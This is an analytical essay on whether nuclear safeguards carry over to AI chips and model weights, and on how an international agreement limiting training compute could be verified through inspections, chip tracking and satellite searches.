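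A deeper difference is that civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart for chips than for uranium. Iran's Bushehr power station runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, whereas weapons normally need about 90 percent. An inspector who measures the enrichment can tell that the fuel would need much more processing before it could be used in a bomb. No measurement of an H100 chip shows whether it will train a shopping assistant or a system for choosing military targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a similar example from missile inspections. The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can detect what harm an AI model might do.

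The short life of chips makes mistakes less harmful. Plutonium that disappears today will still be usable in a bomb centuries from now, whereas a smuggled chip will be outdated within a few years. However, inspectors would have to register millions of new chips every year.

The idea of a dangerous quantity transfers least well to computing power. Nuclear experts estimate a country's "breakout time", the least time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The equivalent for a cluster of chips is the time needed to train a given model. Training a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 on 760 H100s would take about five months, but better methods would cut that to about 19 days in two years. If the significant quantity of plutonium shrank at the same rate, it would fall from 8 kilograms to 1 in two years, and inspectors would need to visit eight times as often.

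### Do the objections defeat the comparison?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects nuclear controls as a model for AI. One of its reasons is that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one transforms its position. It argues that AI is more like electricity or aircraft carriers, whose value to a country grows with their quality and quantity.

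This is a strong objection to copying the significant quantity, because no number of chips separates a harmless country from a dangerous one. But it also means inspectors can tolerate larger errors when counting chips. Missing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 may mean missing a bomb, whereas a cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train the largest models. If the aim is to know roughly how much computing power a rival has, an error of a few percent hardly matters. The article acknowledges that a breakthrough to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, in which case inspectors would need to be much stricter.

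AI Frontiers also argues that governments can't withhold any AI input the way they can withhold enriched uranium, because chips are smuggled and Chinese firms may eventually make equivalents. The article describes nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only while its members have something that others can't get elsewhere. By that test, chip controls can work for now, since Huawei's output is still under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Nuclear controls have leaked too, as when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The objection refutes the case for trying to keep advanced AI from China permanently, but not the case for delaying it.

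A more damaging objection is that people can copy knowledge and finished models. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, accept much of this. Leaked bomb designs have often not been enough to spread nuclear weapons, because the recipient still has to obtain the uranium. But anyone who copies a model's weights can skip training, the step that needs the most chips.

Copying therefore weakens the comparison most for terrorist groups, the actors who most worry Hendrycks and colleagues. Such a group is unlikely to train an advanced model, but it might run a published one on a few dozen chips or fewer, and nobody can track chips well enough to rule that out. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Chip controls would work better against a large state, which needs chips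 to train new models and to run enough copies for an army or an economy. AI Frontiers predicts that states will want fewer controlled chips if free models become good enough for most business and military work, but demand for chips still exceeds supply.

The last objection is that governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz worry that companies competing for first place may undervalue national interests, and AI Frontiers notes that firms can profit by spreading their models widely.

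Privately owned assets can still be accounted for. American companies have been able to own nuclear fuel since 1964, and the IAEA deals with governments, which must make their companies keep proper records. But private ownership makes chip controls harder to introduce. A government that owns a stockpile can decide to declare it, but the US government would have to make cloud companies reveal commercial secrets, and chipmakers are already resisting location checks. AI is also a much larger part of ordinary business than nuclear technology ever was. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so strict controls on it inconvenience relatively few people.

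### Uses that don't need a close likeness

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many share the doubts above and add that there is no agreement on the dangers of AI like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. But Hatz finds that writers often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike.

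Some analysts borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Proposals for AI that lock in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. The plan also shows that great powers have seriously discussed giving up control of a new technology, which makes bold ideas for AI easier to raise.

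Hatz's conclusion is a fair answer to critics who dismiss the comparison because the technologies differ. But she selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough detail. This selection made it likely that she would find the analogy useful. Her conclusion also gives little support to the stronger claim that nuclear inspection methods would work on chips, because whether they would work depends on the technical details.

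### Why nobody can keep accounts of data

Nuclear accounting works because a plant that loses 5 kilograms of uranium to theft has 5 kilograms less in stock. Someone who copies a 4-terabyte collection of training data, or a model's weights, leaves the owner with the complete original, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

The size of a dataset is also a poor guide to its value. Mercor's 1,928 tasks noticeably improved an Alibaba model, while a much larger set of web pages might add nothing. The American thresholds for personal data limit how many people's records a company may pass on in certain deals, but an inspector can't use them to work out how many copies exist.

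A better nuclear precedent for data is the protection of bomb designs. Governments keep these secret, vet the people who see them and punish leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend similar steps for weights and research ideas, such as limiting access to staff who need it and testing companies' defences. Measuring the amount of data, which helps in few other cases, is useful here because the weights of a large model take time to send out. A developer can therefore also protect them by limiting how much data leaves its computers.

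Secrecy has a worse record than material accounting, though. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime American bomb programme despite its heavy security. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting AI companies against a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They therefore aim only to stop terrorists and employees who might leak model weights on principle, and even that requires preventing every leak.

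### Which nuclear practices transfer?

| Nuclear practice | AI chips | Data and model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export lists agreed among suppliers | Yes, while few firms make the best chips | Only for narrow categories |
| Declared inventories | Yes, and counting is easier | No |
| Seals, cameras and surprise visits | Yes, to check location | No, but access logs can help |
| Verified disposal | Yes | No, since a copy may remain |
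| Fixed significant quantity | No, officials would have to keep revising it | No |
| Finding hidden material by its radiation | No | No |
| Secrecy and vetting of staff | Yes, for chip designs | Yes, but one leak can be permanent |

In principle, states could strike a bargain over AI like the one behind the NPT. "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz covers, would share the benefits of AI with states that regulate their own developers, and would restrict supplies to other states. The UAE's 2026 agreement is somewhat similar because the country gets chips on American conditions, but it involves only one supplier and one customer. Washington also attaches conditions to H200 sales to China, but doesn't promise future supplies. Another study in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop other countries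 from getting them. The United States and China don't yet seem to agree on what they would both gain from limiting AI.

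## Could an international agreement on computing power be verified?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying, because a country that held back alone could fall behind without becoming any safer. Export controls already involve some checking, but one government writes those rules and can stop deliveries to a buyer that breaks them. Under an agreement between rivals, each country would have to open its data centres to the other.

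### What the main proposals would do

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the mildest of the main proposals. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for advanced AI, check whether countries followed them, and help countries share the benefits. It would not ban models of any particular size, but a company planning to train a model with more than about 10²⁶ operations would face extra scrutiny, such as a risk assessment before training and independent tests afterwards.

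Countries would join to get chips. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. Belfield argues that this threat would work because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. The agency would grow in stages, starting with joint testing by governments' AI safety institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

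Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits on training:

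- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after the developer had disclosed its code and data.
- Above 10²⁴, the treaty would ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Within 120 days, governments would have to make sure that every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s was in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly a 47th of what a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without an American licence. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring limit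 and two years to reach the level at which training would be banned.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop training above an agreed limit. Some would be built into chips, such as a cap on operations or a licence that the owner has to renew. Others are a chip registry, customer checks, export controls and production quotas. The paper compares the system to income tax, where employers withhold tax from wages and auditors check the accounts later. A cap inside a chip is like withholding because it blocks a forbidden run before it happens, and an inspection is like an audit. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that several of the hardware controls aren't ready.

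### A thousandfold disagreement about the limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures for a ban. Two of those four appear above, and the others are *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The comparison here adds Belfield's proposal and converts the cluster limits from operations per second into H100s.

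| Proposal | Ban on training above | Scrutiny, monitoring or licence above | Limit on the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |
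| Belfield's agency | None | 10²⁶ FLOP | None listed |

The figure in the pause button proposal is the least firm. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as an example of the limits regulators discuss, and they want an expert panel to revise whatever limit governments choose.

GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have broken the two lowest bans but not the two highest. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, would have broken only the lowest. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above their limit in mid-2025. They set it so low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because better algorithms will let developers get more capability from each operation. But a low limit catches more harmless work and, as the inspection figures below show, costs far more to enforce.

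*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation and other high-profile proposals. Most drafters also expect to revise their thresholds. For example, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium under which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

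Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would need to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find undeclared chips.

### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Suppose a company declares that it spent March training a medical model on 10,000 H100s and stayed below the limit. Inspectors can't confirm this by walking through the building, because a permitted run and a banned one use the same machines. They could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computing as the original.

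Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes checking samples instead:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that in practice no other data would produce. The company keeps the copy, and the hash is stored for inspectors.
2. The company keeps a "training transcript", which records the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
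3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering, read their hashes and ask for the transcript that accounts for each one.
4. A trusted computer starts from one saved version of the weights, repeats a short stretch of the training, and compares the result with the next saved version.

The two results should be close but needn't be identical, because hardware introduces small variations. If the company trained a much larger model than it declared, its transcript shouldn't lead to the weights that the chip recorded. It isn't yet known whether a company could invent a false transcript that passes. Shavit thinks tests could probably catch this, but presents it as an unsolved research problem.

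Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Shavit imagines a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 10²⁵ run lasting 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of them. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that takes about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. (Strictly, the method only guarantees catching runs that reach twice the limit.)

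A lower limit requires more inspectors, since a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. By the same arithmetic, a 10²⁴ limit would require about 2,300 inspectors, and a 10²⁷ limit only two or three. The number of inspectors also rises with the world's computing power. Shavit assumes a world stock equal to 30 million H100s. The actual stock was around 20 million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone will add about 23 million in 2026, so these inspector estimates are already too low.

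Re-running samples shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes also accounting for each cluster's total computing, partly by measuring its power. At full load, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. If the operator declares a job that needs 2,000 of them and says that the rest are idle, a reading close to 10 megawatts would suggest undeclared work. A declared job that runs much more slowly than it should is also suspicious.

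Network traffic gives separate evidence. Devices on the cables could record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors could compare it with what the declared job would produce. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so heavy traffic would be hard to explain if the cluster were only answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues suggest fitting some clusters with slow connections so that they can run finished models but can't train large ones. This restriction works with the algorithms of 2025, but training methods that need less communication would weaken it, which is one reason their treaty would restrict research on such methods.

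### Checking without exposing secrets

An AI company's model weights, data and code are among its most valuable assets, so it is reluctant to show them to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies the computers and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The inspected country controls the room around them, including every cable and everyone who leaves. The cluster can then take in a large amount of secret data and release only a very small result, such as "pass" or "fail".

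Chips with suitable security features could do something similar without a special room, by running an agreed test on encrypted data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But an agreement between rivals would need much better security than the pilot did, and even lone researchers on small budgets have broken such features. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

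Baker and colleagues see advantages in separate sensors and network devices, which owners could add to existing chips. Each side would worry that the other had built a spying or sabotage function into the devices, so both would have to approve a simple public design, watch the devices being made and take some apart at random. Until engineers have built such equipment and tested it against attacks, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work are available now, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

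Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitored chips. They argue that if every check leaves doubt, inspectors can insist on switching the chips off, and anyone can verify that a building has no power. The argument is technically sound but less convincing politically, because by then a country's banks and hospitals may depend on the cluster.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the foundry through packaging and testing to a declared data centre, and members would refuse to send chips anywhere else. A factory that refused monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. Location checks, which the United States already wants for its exports, could confirm that chips stay in their declared data centres.

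Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, since most are useful for only a few years. Selling the equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then leave, able to make chips for many years. The coalition could also cap yearly production so that nobody builds up a surplus. Anyone retiring a chip would need a certificate of destruction.

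Belfield suggests that a registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover most of the world's supply but leave out Huawei. An agreement with China would also need inspectors in Huawei's supply chain, including factories whose progress the United States has spent years trying to slow. China might hesitate to show American officials how far those factories have progressed. Koopmanschap and Barten think the tracking problem can be solved today, but they assume that each government enforces the rules at home and don't examine how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance.

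### Finding hidden capacity

The third task is the hardest, because inspectors have to look for something that may not exist. If tracking of new chips works, they mainly have to search once, for the chips that already exist when the agreement starts.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, though one owner is very unlikely to have them all.

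A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has located buildings that hold only about 15 percent of the total, though it searched just for the largest sites and used only public information.

Satellites work well for finding data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, because data centres of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Searching for smaller data centres also means checking many more places. An earlier study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and colleagues similarly think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite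 difficult below 100.

A facility at the edge of reliable detection can still do a great deal. Suppose 10,000 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the two lowest bans in the table and well below the two highest. The cluster would pass 10²⁴ in about three days and 10²⁵ in about a month, but would take eight years to reach 10²⁷.

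| Ban | H100s needed to reach it in one year, at 40 percent of peak |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 80,000 |

Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding 80,000 chips but very little chance of finding 80. A government that signed a 10²⁷ ban could therefore be fairly confident that nobody was breaking it, although Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Under a 10²⁴ ban, the government would depend mainly on other governments to police their own territory, using sales records, mandatory reporting and informants.

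These estimates are uncertain. The 10,000 figure is based on a single public analysis whose sample included few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do much better than outsiders with satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that deliberate concealment needs more study, and they leave out gaming chips and ordinary processors.

### Why a limit on computing may need a limit on research

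A fixed ban, like any fixed threshold, weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in two years. About 1,100 H100s could do that in 90 days, which is far fewer chips than satellites can reliably find.

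Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would soon have to find clusters too small to detect. Scher and colleagues instead propose restricting research on more efficient training and better AI chips. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that it is necessary to make the ban last.

Restrictions on AI research are even harder to verify than restrictions on training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and many ideas that look good in small tests fail in big ones, so a ban could slow progress without stopping it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort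 to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

Inspectors could monitor people instead of chips, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the relevant skills. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, resident auditors at AI companies and software that reviews the companies' code. Monitoring where researchers work and what they type would be seriously intrusive, and a repressive government could easily misuse it. Monitoring people may also come too late, because Scher expects AI systems, which can be copied like any other program, to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect.

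Baker and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from the same trend. They doubt that any agreement could permanently stop a given ability from spreading, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models closely enough to prepare defences before others catch up. A limit that rises with the frontier would suit that aim, and inspectors could keep looking for large clusters.

### Inspecting private and military sites

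Most large AI data centres belong to companies, and companies have successfully resisted inspections before. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Governments do station inspectors in private businesses when they think the danger justifies it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors are Americans. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a Chinese official could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run in Texas, and an American official could do the same in Shanghai.

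The draft agreement would let owners keep their chips, though some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. If the US government had to seize property, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

Military computers are a bigger obstacle. An army won't want foreigners near machines that hold its plans, but an agreement that exempted military sites would leave an obvious place for a secret project. Scher and colleagues propose a compromise with more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Other countries may consider that unfair, and engineers still have to develop the automated checks.

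For suspected violations, the draft treaty borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. According to Scher, no country has ever used that right. A weakness of the AI version is that it needs the agreement of every member of the coalition's executive council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes against it.

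The two powers would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their first arms agreements, when Moscow wouldn't accept inspectors on its soil. Satellites suited those agreements because missile silos are large and don't move, but they are much less useful for checking what a computer is doing.

### Responding to violations

Verification will produce doubtful cases more often than proof. An undeclared training run or a faulty cooling system could each cause a high power reading. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps: ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand closer monitoring for a time, and then ask the owner to pause the cluster or accept a limited penalty. Rivals may still interpret the same evidence differently, particularly if one of them is looking for a reason to leave the agreement.

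If a violation is clear, the other side can stop complying too, impose sanctions or withhold chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would also authorise "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions could target countries that never joined. The draft justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone.

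The threat to attack a data centre is most credible against weak countries, because an attack on one in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is supposed to prevent. Baker and colleagues hope that penalties would deter violations and never be used. For that to happen, every member must believe that inspectors would catch it if it broke the treaty and that the other members would act.

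### Countries without much computing power

An agreement also has to cover countries that have few chips today, because a developer could otherwise move there. Belfield expects it to draw the same complaint that poorer countries have long made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, might also resent new conditions.

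Belfield's agency would offer such countries training, computing facilities and shared projects in return. Scher and colleagues offer less. Members could own AI chips and use existing models under supervision, while outsiders would get neither chips nor chipmaking equipment. The United States and China would make the main decisions, and other countries could join the council only if both agreed. Small states might accept this if they feared superintelligence as much as the drafters do, but otherwise the agreement would look like two superpowers protecting their lead.

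Taiwan needs its own verification arrangement, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

The proposals differ most on China's role. Scher and colleagues make it a joint leader. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of general hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency without China might keep allies from undercutting each other's safety rules, but it wouldn't show whether rivals can verify each other's restraint.

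### The UN call and the Paris Call

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In 2023 he had supported an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. Independent oversight is closest to Belfield's agency, but a year is very little time to set one up. The IAEA began work in 1957, and its members did not agree on the model for full nuclear inspections until the early 1970s.

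On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

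The Paris promises resemble the first stages of Belfield's plan, in which governments test models and share what they learn. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with openness and confidence-building, because they accept that neither the United States nor China is ready for a ban. But testing a model that a company chooses to present is much easier than showing that the company has no others. The reported Paris commitments don't include declaring chips or admitting inspectors, and the two countries that stayed out have about 90 percent of the world's computing power.
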